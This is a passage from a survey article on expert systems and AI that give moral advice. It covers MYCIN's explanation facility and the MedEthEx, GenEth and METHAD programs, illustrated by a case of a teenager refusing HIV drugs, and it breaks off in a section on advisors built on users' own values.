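# Ethical requirements for expert systems and AI that give moral advice

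## Expert systems and the question of machine moral advice

Moral advice is guidance on what someone ought to do, which they are free to reject. People get it from friends, priests and colleagues, and many large hospitals offer it through clinical ethics consultation, in which trained ethicists help staff, patients and families with morally hard cases. An artificial moral advisor is a machine that gives such advice, whether or not it was built to. The first candidates were expert systems, programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to a case and return a recommendation. Today, people who take a moral problem to a machine are more likely to use a chatbot. Chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language.

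In the mid-1980s, physicians, lawyers and computer scientists were already asking what limits to place on machines that give advice. Later writers fall into three groups. Some want a machine that learns to make moral judgments from expert ethicists. Others would limit machines to helping people apply or examine the values they already hold. The most sceptical think that nobody should act on a machine's moral advice.

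### A patient who refuses his drugs

*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a case from one author's work as a hospital ethicist. A 17-year-old has been HIV positive since birth and has taken antiretroviral drugs, which control the virus, all his life. He comes into hospital for a minor, unrelated treatment, finds the routine of medical interventions too much, and starts refusing the antiretrovirals.

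Stopping the drugs carries serious health risks, and his refusal distresses the nurses. But he is a mature minor, someone under age who can understand his treatment, and over the years he has shown that he understands his situation clearly. The nurses are just as troubled by the thought of forcing the drugs on him, which they would have to do twice a day, indefinitely, for the medication to work.

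So the staff have duties to protect his health and to respect his decision, and they cannot fully fulfill both. More medical knowledge would help, but even with an exact forecast of what the virus will do without treatment, they might still not know whether to override him. That is a moral question, of the kind an artificial moral advisor would have to answer or help the staff answer.

### How an expert system works

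The best-documented early expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) reserve the term "expert system" for programs that offer expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that their builders can easily extend with new knowledge.

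An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores what specialists know about the field, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then conclude C". Engineers write these rules down in long sessions with the specialists. The inference engine is separate software that applies the rules to a case. It can chain forward from the data, deriving B from A and then C from B. MYCIN mostly chained backward. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, searched for rules that could establish it, and prompted the physician for any missing facts those rules needed. Many of the rules included a number for the strength of the evidence, because medical rules of thumb usually have exceptions.

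Another component, the explanation facility, let the physician inspect the program's reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample consultation. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists the facts established so far (the organism's shape, its reaction to a stain and its need for oxygen) and displays the rule it is trying to apply, under which those facts and an infection from outside the hospital are strong evidence, weighted at 0.8, for one particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level and shows what the category is for. Typing HOW moves down to the source of a fact. For the stain result, the program replies that the physician entered it at question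 11.

MYCIN's builders had a moral reason for the explanation component as well as a commercial one. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of their book, Buchanan and Shortliffe observed that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do to patients, so they must understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate before they act on it. In the group's survey of 200 physicians, high-quality explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

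MYCIN could show its rules but could not justify them, however. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes this problem, which Clancey found when he tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students. One rule applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available. It names three bacteria as possible causes and gives each a weight. MYCIN could display this rule but could not explain why steroids should point to those bacteria, because the specialists had used that reason to write the rule without putting it into the knowledge base. Clancey noted that the omission matters because an expert can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about its justification.

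The point applies to ethics almost unchanged. Suppose that a program contains the rule "honour a refusal if the patient understands its consequences". It will return the same answer for the 17-year-old as for a patient who refuses a haircut before surgery, unless someone foresaw the difference and wrote a further rule. The rule has a purpose, but a program that stores only the rule cannot detect cases where following it would not serve that purpose.

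A large language model differs from an expert system on nearly all of these points. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of text instead of giving it a list of rules that one specialist wrote and another could check. The model composes its answer piece by piece by calculating, as Byrnes and Robinson put it, the most likely continuations of the text it receives, and further training shapes which continuations it produces. Its range is also much wider. MYCIN covered only a few fields of infectious disease and could not address a refusal of treatment, while a chatbot can discuss the antiretroviral case, the family's objections to the outcome and the wording of a note to the ward in one sitting. A chatbot will also give reasons on request, but these are more generated text, whereas MYCIN answered WHY by printing the rule it was using. Much of the later argument depends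 on whether the chatbot's text reports what produced its recommendation.

### Advising, deciding and acting

A machine in the 17-year-old's hospital could advise, decide or act in his case. It advises if it gives a recommendation and the staff then make up their minds. It decides if hospital policy requires the staff to carry out whatever it returns. It acts if its output operates the equipment with nobody in between. The same software could do any of these, depending on how the hospital arranges its work, so inspecting the program alone would not show which one it was doing.

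Nearly everyone who wrote about expert systems in the 1980s wanted them to be only decision aids, which inform a person's decision without replacing it. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989), a review of a report on the systems' benefits and risks by a working party of the Council for Science and Society, draws the same distinction. For Tebbutt, the worst systems control equipment such as missiles and power stations without human intervention, or trade with one another until they all issue sell orders and none will buy. The good ones guide a benefits clerk through complicated regulations, or prompt an adviser at a Citizens' Advice office to ask a client the right questions, and leave the person's autonomy and responsibility intact.

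Tridle, Chen and Zand (1995), in *Building expert critics for ethical issue testing*, proposed reversing the usual order of work with a decision aid. In an "expert critic", the person produces a solution first and the program then criticises it. Their version checks for ethical issues the person may have missed. With such a system, the nurses would write down what they meant to do about the antiretrovirals, and why, before the program offered anything. This leaves the first judgement to the person, but gives less help to someone who has no idea where to begin.

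The line between advising and acting also shifts over time as people get used to automation. John Fox, writing about medical decision systems in *ERCIM News*, recalled that people once thought it outrageous to let an automated system land an aircraft full of passengers. They now take it for granted, partly because autolanders can land in conditions in which a human pilot could not. Fox asked whether a medical system that could run by itself should ever do so, and if not, why not. The aviation example works well for medicine but poorly for ethics, because everybody agrees on what a safe landing is and an airline can count safe landings. The nurses in the antiretroviral case disagree with each other about what a good outcome would be, and are just as conflicted individually.

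### The question in medicine and management

Research on computer-aided diagnosis began in the 1960s with high hopes. The ethical debate started before many programs had reached hospital wards, so the early writers were mostly anticipating problems. As late as March 1987, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians.

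In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985), Miller, Schaffner and Meisel, a physician, a philosopher and a lawyer, asked when it is appropriate to use a medical program and who should use it. They also asked what legal status a program's advice has, how regulators, physicians and patients could find out whether a program is safe, and whether programs would communicate well enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings. They admitted to having few definitive answers. The same questions, asked about programs that give moral advice, could serve as an agenda for the present debate.

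A year later in Australia, Wigan (1986) argued in *Ethical considerations in automated decision support delivery* that expert systems would force a new interpretation of two old legal ideas, due care and professional liability. Professionals are responsible for the advice they give, but an expert system copies their judgement and delivers it to people they never meet. Wigan's examples were medical and nutritional advice. He held that ethical problems faced both those who extract the expert's knowledge and those who choose to rely on the result, as well as the professional societies to which they belong. His *Legal and Ethical Issues in Expert Systems Used in Planning* (1987) extended the warning to planners and lawyers. He later remarked that nearly forty years passed before the public took these issues seriously.

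In *Ethical considerations concerning computers in medicine in the 1980s*, de Dombal (1987) used four existing principles of medical ethics to sort the difficulties of using computers to support clinical decisions. The principles are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and have become the standard headings of medical ethics. *There is a Place for it*, an interview-based study of AI in mental health practice, defines beneficence as the duty to act in the patient's best interest, non-maleficence as the duty to avoid harming the patient, autonomy as respect for the patient's right to make informed decisions, and justice as the fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of health care.

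The principles are not ranked. In the antiretroviral case, beneficence favours giving the drugs and autonomy favours honouring the refusal, and each can outweigh the other in some circumstances, so the staff must still weigh them. The literature conflates two uses of the principles. De Dombal used them to judge the computer, asking whether it benefits patients, harms them, and leaves them their choices. Later medical ethics programs, including MedEthEx and METHAD, use the principles as considerations to weigh in reaching a verdict. A program could weigh autonomy carefully in its recommendations and still do badly by De Dombal's criteria if the hospital used it in a way that gave patients no say.

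By the early 1990s, the worry had spread to management research, which dealt with decisions made by companies. An expert system depends on its information, its inferential rules and its criteria for deciding, and any of these can be faulty. Critics in this field were concerned about letting such systems make decisions with a moral side because the systems lack human intelligence, lack emotions and values, and may contain bias, introduced by design or by accident. They considered "artificial ethics" science fiction. They concluded that companies should use expert systems only for advice, and that managers should not regard using one as relieving them of legal or ethical responsibility.

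Some of these objections have weakened over time, while others have become stronger. The objection about intelligence was strong against a program with a few hundred rules and no grasp of anything outside them, but it has lost most of its force against models that can follow an unfamiliar case and argue about it at length. The objection about emotions and values was always harder to assess, since people take moral guidance from books of case studies, which have no emotions either. It holds if good moral judgement requires feeling the weight of what is at stake, and philosophers disagree about that. The objection about hidden bias has become stronger because a manager could in principle check an expert system's rules for bias, while a language model has no such rules to read and its biases show only in what it produces.

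Bias also somewhat weakens the first practical conclusion. Keeping a machine in an advisory role protects people from its errors only if the person receiving the advice can recognise them, and a manager who has not noticed a bias in the advice cannot correct for it.

Most of this literature treats the moral question as a side effect of medical or commercial advice, even though the systems giving that advice have values built into them. The Council for Science and Society's working party listed, among the ways an expert system can go wrong, the possibility that the people affected by its conclusions do not share its built-in values. Whitby (2011), in *On Computable Morality*, addressed moral advice directly and asked, "Is humanity ready or willing to accept machines as moral advisors?" He wrote that machines were already being used to give moral advice, and even to make moral decisions, and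 that nobody could tell how people would react once they noticed.

Whitby distinguished whether machines can be built to give moral advice from whether they should be, but added that the two questions overlap because some technical approaches may be acceptable and others not. Conventional rule-based systems, for instance, may be more predictable than other kinds of AI. His question about acceptance also combines two questions. Observation can show whether people will accept moral advice from a machine, and the popularity of chatbots is already strong evidence that they will. Philosophers dispute whether people would be right to accept it, which cannot be settled directly by counting users.

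### The requirements in dispute

Four demands recur from the 1980s onwards. Almost nobody rejects any of them outright, but people disagree about what it takes to meet them and whether a machine that gives moral advice can meet them.

One requirement is that a system tell people its advice comes from a machine and give reasons for that advice. Disclosure is easy, but giving reasons is harder. MYCIN's history shows that a program can report the rule it applied without being able to explain why the rule is a good one. The Dutch Centre for Ethics and Health (CEG, 2018) warned that medical expert systems were becoming less transparent as they grew more complex, including about the normative choices behind their recommendations.

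Another requirement is that a human being should make the decision. In their textbook chapter *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014) argued that software should not overrule a human decision, because specially trained human beings remain, so far, best able to care for other human beings. That reason depends on performance, so it would no longer apply if a machine gave better advice than the staff. Someone who believes that the 17-year-old is owed a decision by a person would keep the rule even then.

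Goodman and his co-authors also wanted builders to evaluate and validate their tools, and to examine a tool's effects on institutions as well as its accuracy. Accuracy has a fairly clear meaning for a program like MYCIN, because a laboratory can often eventually identify the organism. But no laboratory test can show that honouring the boy's refusal was correct. Tests of moral advice need another standard, such as expert agreement or the quality of the reasoning, and each candidate is open to objection.

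The last requirement is that a person answer for the result. The management critics placed that duty on the manager, while Wigan spread it more widely. Graber and Bailey (2016), in *The wizard behind the curtain*, went further and argued that some software designers should count as health care providers, explicitly bound by the same four principles as doctors and nurses. Clinicians would still be responsible, and the CEG saw a possible conflict between using expert systems and the professional responsibility of doctors. It also asked whether it would be ethical to choose not to use the systems if they came to meet people's expectations. A hospital with no ethicist on call has some reason to ask this, since the nurses caring for the boy will have to act at the next dose whether or not anyone advises them.

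## Verdicts learned from expert ethicists

A program that only set out the nurses' dilemma more clearly would leave them with the same choice. Some designers have therefore built programs that recommend an option, based on what they have learned from the verdicts of people with more experience of such cases.

The argument for these programs starts from the poor conditions in which people often make moral decisions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a kidney transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney before it deteriorated. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees work in better conditions, but their members rarely have time to read everything,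 meetings are often too short for everyone to speak fully, and groupthink is a danger.

Demand for advice is also likely to exceed the supply of people who can give it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, expected medical research to keep producing new dilemmas and an ageing population to face more end-of-life decisions. A program can be available at any hour and gives the same answer to the same inputs each time.

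If the program works from an explicit rule, people can also read the rule, whereas the surgeon's thinking at 3 a.m. leaves no such record. Anderson and Anderson (2015) argue in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that such rules can be audited, and that a user can trace each part of a rule back to the cases that produced it.

Almost any program can give fast, consistent recommendations, but they are only worth having if the judgements behind them are good. The designers therefore had to decide whose judgements to use and how to extract a rule from them.

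### How MedEthEx learned its rule

Computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson first built a utilitarian program called JEREMY. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplied the two figures, added up the products for everyone affected, and recommended the action with the highest total. The team abandoned this approach because it can justify killing one person to save five, which conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions.

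They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and told people to rely on intuition. The team worried that this would let people rationalise whatever they wanted to do. They proposed collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program work out the procedure that those verdicts imply.

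The result was MedEthEx, a program that deals with one dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker's only options are to try again to change the patient's mind or to accept the refusal as final. The program uses nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, three of the four principles of medical ethics.

Each option gets a score on each duty. If refusing is likely to cause severe harm, trying again scores +2 on nonmaleficence and accepting scores −2. For lesser harm the scores are +1 and −1, and for no harm both are 0. Beneficence is scored the same way, but on the improvement in the patient's quality of life instead of harm. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation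 sufficiently and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. Users answer questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into scores.

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them, taking the verdicts from the project's ethicist and from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column is the better option's scores minus the worse option's.

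| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Drug that only eases symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, because the patient wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
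| Safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. Each row in the table supplies a positive example, in which the first option beats the second. Swapping the options gives a negative example. The program starts with a rule so general that every option beats every other. It then tightens the rule by raising the minimum difference that a duty must reach, until the rule covers no negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

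MedEthEx ended up with four clauses, and an option is preferable if it satisfies any one of them:

- Its autonomy difference is at least 3, whatever the other differences are.
- Its nonmaleficence difference is at least −1, its beneficence difference at least −3 and its autonomy difference at least −1.
- Its nonmaleficence difference is at least 1 and its autonomy difference at least −2.
- Its beneficence difference is at least 3 and its autonomy difference at least −2.

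In the case of the patient who refuses the antibiotic, the program tests whether accepting the refusal is preferable by subtracting the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting. The difference is −4 for nonmaleficence (−2 minus 2), −4 for beneficence, and 3 for autonomy (2 minus −1). This satisfies the first clause, so the program recommends accepting the refusal even though the patient will probably die. To test whether trying again is preferable, the program reverses the subtraction and gets 4, 4 and −3. All four clauses require an autonomy difference above −3, so trying again satisfies none of them.

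In ordinary language, the health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues found that this rule also gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases. They noted that it supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help, since any harm is enough to justify a challenge, while a loss of benefit must be large.

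The rule neatly solves a very small problem. It recommends accepting the refusal in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous. In the other nine, it recommends trying again, except in the two where there is no harm and little or no benefit at stake. The rule itself is simple, but somebody must first judge whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which is harder.

The case of the 17-year-old shows how much depends on this. He is not an adult, so he falls outside MedEthEx's remit, but suppose his hospital treated his refusal as an adult's. Stopping the antiretrovirals risks severe harm and gives up a large benefit. If the nurses consider his refusal fully autonomous, the scores match the antibiotic case and the program recommends accepting it. If they think exhaustion with hospital routine is distorting his choice, accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The differences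 in favour of trying again become 4, 4 and −2, which satisfies the third clause, so a one-point change based on the nurses' judgement reverses the recommendation.

### GenEth and the features that ethicists leave out

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties and scales in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) instead describes a program that builds its list of relevant features in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, enters a case, names the features that matter in it and how strongly each is present, and states which action is better. GenEth then infers duties to increase or reduce those features and learns a rule the same way MedEthEx does.

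The program also checks the ethicist's verdicts against one another. Suppose an ethicist enters two refusals of treatment with identical scores, but accepts one and challenges the other. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the scores do not show, either because the ethicist has left out a relevant feature or because the scale is too coarse.

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the scale problem with a dilemma about whether a car should take control from its driver. A scale from −1 to +1 was enough to rate harm to people until they added a case in which the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay while another vehicle follows so closely that it will hit the car. That case needed a scale from −2 to +2.

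This is useful even to someone who would never follow the program's recommendation. When ethicists disagree, the entries show whether they noticed different features, differed on how strongly a feature was present, or gave it different weight. For example, the boy's nurses might discover that they all give his autonomy the same weight and disagree only about how tired he is.

To test the rules that GenEth produced, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and counted how often their answers matched the program's. The questions covered medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and there was no question on which a majority disagreed with it.

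The result is weaker than it looks because about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had trained on, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. The team had chosen medicine in 2006 partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed with one another more than other applied ethicists did. Anderson and Anderson respond that people are less likely to want an autonomous system in such a sensitive area. That is a reasonable answer about robots, but hospital staff want advice on these refusals in particular.

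### METHAD and a wider range of cases

MedEthEx covers one question about one kind of patient. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presented METHAD ("medical ethical advisor"), a program that advises on whether to go ahead with a medical intervention. It covers many kinds of case, including those involving minors and patients who cannot decide for themselves.

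The designers, at the Technical University of Munich, first had to pick a moral theory. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether consequences, rules or character make an action right, and hospital ethicists cannot reopen that argument for every case. Meier, Hein and colleagues explain on the project's public page, *METHAD*, that they chose the four principles because these provide a common set of factors for every type of case, which a programmer can turn into numbers.

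The user enters up to twenty facts about the case. These include the patient's present health, the treatment's probable effect on the length and quality of life, its risks, and the patient's willingness to take them. The facts about autonomy include the patient's age group and capacity to decide. If that capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well an advance directive fits the situation or how well a relative knows the patient's wishes.

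METHAD processes these facts with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as "capacity to decide" or "autonomy". Weighted connections carry influence from node to node, and a weight can be positive or negative. At each step, a node multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. An S-shaped curve then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

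new value = S(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the values of the nodes that feed into this one, the w's are their weights, and S is the curve. As an invented example, suppose autonomy depends on capacity with a weight of 2 and on being an adult with a weight of 1. With the common curve S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a fully capable adult has a total of 3 and an autonomy value of about 0.95. A fully capable 17-year-old has a total of 2 and a value of about 0.88, and an adult without capacity has a total of 1 and a value of about 0.73.

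The autonomy node passes its value to other nodes, and the network repeats the calculation until the values settle. The output node holds a number between 0 (strongly against the intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour), and a value of 0.5 or higher counts as approval.

The designers decided which nodes to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists' verdicts. It combines the best sets into a new generation, makes occasional random changes, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

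METHAD learned from verdicts on 69 cases, most of them the kind that reach clinical ethics committees. The team took the cases from published collections so that the habits of one hospital or country would not dominate. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide, so some of the verdicts were predictions of what ethicists would say.

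The team trained the program on two thirds of the cases and compared its recommendations on the remaining third with the human verdicts, using three different splits. Meier and colleagues report that it agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen ones. On the 0-to-1 scale, its recommendations differed from the human verdicts by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. The weaker results on unseen cases suggest that the network had partly fitted the peculiarities of its training cases. Each test set also held only 23 of the 69 cases, so 75% agreement means about six disagreements, and a few cases either way would change the figure noticeably.

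One example on the public page for METHAD is a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The benefit would be enormous and the risk minimal, so the output first rises sharply in favour of treating. As the calculation continues, the patient's full capacity to decide lowers it again. METHAD finally recommends against treatment, as most ethicists would.

At first, when fully competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, METHAD leaned too far toward treating them against their will. Its output was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the human verdict. Many training cases had paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to go ahead, and the network had given that pattern too much weight. The designers added variations in which autonomy was decisive, and the error shrank.

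That was a sensible repair, but it depended on the designers already knowing the right answer. A similar error would remain in a type of case that nobody thought to check. Anyone can inspect METHAD's weights, which makes such errors easier to find than in a large neural network, but a visible weight may not count as a reason.

### Correcting judgements before copying them

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not rely on ethicists' verdicts. They argue that experts often have different values from the community that a hospital serves, and that the public pays for public hospitals. But the public can be misinformed or prejudiced, so their proposed program would predict what people would say if they were informed and unprejudiced. They take this idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

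The same idea appears in philosophy as ideal observer theory. In the version Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use, the disapproval of an informed, rational and impartial observer is evidence that an act is wrong, but does not make it wrong.

Their test case is the allocation of kidneys, for which roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting when they wrote. They call the method a hybrid because it starts with categories that people recognise as morally relevant and then uses machine learning to discover how people weigh them. It has several steps:

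1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They remove duplicates and ambiguities, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the revised list with new participants.
3. They present pairs of patients in which the features conflict, and participants choose who gets the kidney or flip a coin.
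4. A learning program finds the model that best predicts each participant's choices.
5. Further experiments estimate how those choices would change without ignorance, confusion or bias, and the researchers correct the model accordingly.

In preliminary surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not matter. Almost everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should matter. Respondents were divided over criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

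Researchers would measure ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing whether their choices changed. They would measure confusion by varying the number of features shown. If a participant gives great weight to a feature when patients differ in nine respects but not when they differ in three, the extra detail may have overwhelmed the participant. It may also have given them a good reason to change their mind, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these explanations are hard to tell apart.

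Researchers would begin to reduce bias by hiding features such as race from participants. This isn't enough, because a postcode can reveal much about race and wealth. They would also compare the chances of being chosen for Black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if those chances differ. They need data on race to do this, even though the model must not use race to choose between patients.

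The surgeon at 3 a.m. could then consult a model of his own judgements, trained on hundreds of his choices in calmer conditions and corrected for these errors. He would still make the decision, but he could be more confident if the model's answer matched his first thought. If it didn't, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call a colleague if there was time.

The corrections give this method a principled way to reject some of the judgements it learns from, which MedEthEx and METHAD lack. Participants also accept this standard, since hardly anybody defends a judgement by saying that they were confused when they made it. But the corrections cannot remove every value that a critic might call a bias. Most participants thought that a patient's smoking, drinking and drug use, even before the diagnosis, should count. The survey would record this as a relevant feature, although someone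 who regards it as punishing people for addiction would call it a prejudice. More information about kidney disease might not settle that disagreement.

### What the designers concede

All these designers limit what they claim. Anderson and colleagues accept that their program can learn only where ethicists agree. They build advisers before machines that act partly because an adviser can hand a disputed case back to the user. Their other reasons are that an adviser can stick to a few kinds of case, that the user can supply facts a machine would struggle to gather, and that the public would probably accept an adviser more readily. Anderson and colleagues had not yet tried to include justice, or tested the rule on other dilemmas that involve the same three duties.

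METHAD also leaves out justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about what makes a distribution of health care fair. It can advise on whether a treatment suits a patient, but not on whether another patient needs the bed more. It advises only on whether to start, continue or stop medical interventions, while clinical ethicists get many other questions.

The designers also worried about facts the program doesn't take as input. If it had no input for quality of life, for instance, it might recommend an extra year of life in excruciating pain. They estimated that it would need hundreds more cases and had no plans to let it run unsupervised.

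In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) repeat that the decisions of ethics committees "cannot be regarded as morally objective". They say they aim to replicate those decisions as closely as possible. They expect such systems to support human judgement for the foreseeable future, perhaps by training students or by giving patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that nobody would bring before a committee.

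Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede several difficulties, mostly to do with complexity. Moral considerations do not have fixed weights that a program can add up. Many people think having five children is a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if that parent has been convicted of child abuse. The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features, people give different answers on different days, and nobody knows a patient's life expectancy exactly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also had not tested all of their proposed corrections.

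### Opinion or justification?

Even if all of these problems were solved and a program matched expert ethicists perfectly, Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* would still object to it. An intuition is not an argument, they say, so if a program reproduces ethicists' intuitions, the only justification for its recommendations is that ethicists share those intuitions. Experiments have also found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. It seems odd to train these machines on human intuitions if human unreliability is a reason for building them.

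Anderson and Anderson (2011) had already defended the practice in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*. They believe in "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", and doubt that ordinary people are the best judges of dilemmas. They follow Ross, who held that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview, Susan Leigh Anderson still held that applied ethicists have an expertise that others lack. But she had come to accept a role for public opinion on new technologies such as driverless cars, mainly because people might otherwise reject cars that would save lives.

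Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from anyone else's. Their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite examined whether ethicists live up to their own moral beliefs. They acknowledge in a note that it did not survey studies of ethicists' intuitions. An ethicist who behaves no better than other people may still be better at analysing a hard case, just as a doctor who smokes may still give good advice about smoking.

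Another criticism concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons' approach would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the shareholders' gains, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. This would be a serious flaw in a program that added up its scores, as JEREMY did. MedEthEx doesn't add them, and its first clause lets a large enough difference in autonomy decide the case, however large the opposing benefit.

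Hooker and Kim have a stronger objection to Anderson and Anderson's view that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They answer that not choosing is itself a choice, and a machine that acts cannot avoid making one. An adviser can leave the decision to its user, but then it gives no help in the cases where people most need it. Where all ethicists agree, the nurses need the program only if they have no ethicist to ask.

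Hooker and Kim would derive rules without an ethicist's intuition, by testing whether an agent's reasons are consistent. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it has to suppose that everyone with those reasons does the same. But then the shop would lock its watches away and nobody could get away with stealing one, so he can't consistently act on those reasons.

On their account, interfering with someone violates autonomy only if that person's behaviour has a coherent rationale. Using the method in a hospital therefore raises a familiar difficulty, because somebody would still have to judge whether "I can't face any more of this" is a coherent rationale for refusing antiretrovirals.

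The Andersons' defence is strongest as a claim about skill. People who have studied hundreds of cases probably notice features that others miss, and GenEth helps by exposing contradictions in their verdicts. Anderson and colleagues compare their procedure to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This provides some justification, because a principle that survives many comparisons has more support than a single hunch. But MedEthEx only changes its rule to fit the verdicts, and leaves the verdicts themselves unrevised.

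A program's verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. As Anderson and colleagues point out, medicine had only recently moved away from a paternalistic model in which the patient had a much less active role. If they had trained MedEthEx on the consensus of an earlier generation, it might have learned to challenge the man who refused the antibiotic, and its rule would have been just as short and easy to inspect. Agreement with ethicists therefore cannot be the only test of a program's advice, and someone has to keep asking whether the ethicists were right. The example does not show that hospitals should prefer human consultants to programs, because a consultant of that generation would probably have given the same advice.

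## Advice built on the user's own values

A program that copies ethicists' verdicts will also copy their mistakes. Some philosophers object even to copying correct verdicts, because doing so would hold users to someone else's moral standard. They think the standard should come from the user, and they have proposed two main kinds of machine. One works out what the user's stated values require in a particular case. The other questions the user's reasoning and leaves the user to decide.

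### Applying the values that users state

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with everyday failures. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but often picks the wrong bin, because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. A shopper who cares about animals has the same trouble choosing eggs. Both have good enough values but lack the time and information to act on them.

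The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would work like a restaurant app, which filters restaurants by price and distance from the user and returns a list. The advisor would add moral criteria, such as whether a restaurant buys meat from intensive farms. It would gather the relevant facts, estimate the consequences of each option, and rank the options by how well they meet the user's criteria. For a strict utilitarian, it would consider only expected utility, the kind of total that JEREMY calculated. For a religious user, it would weigh expected utility against religious rules.

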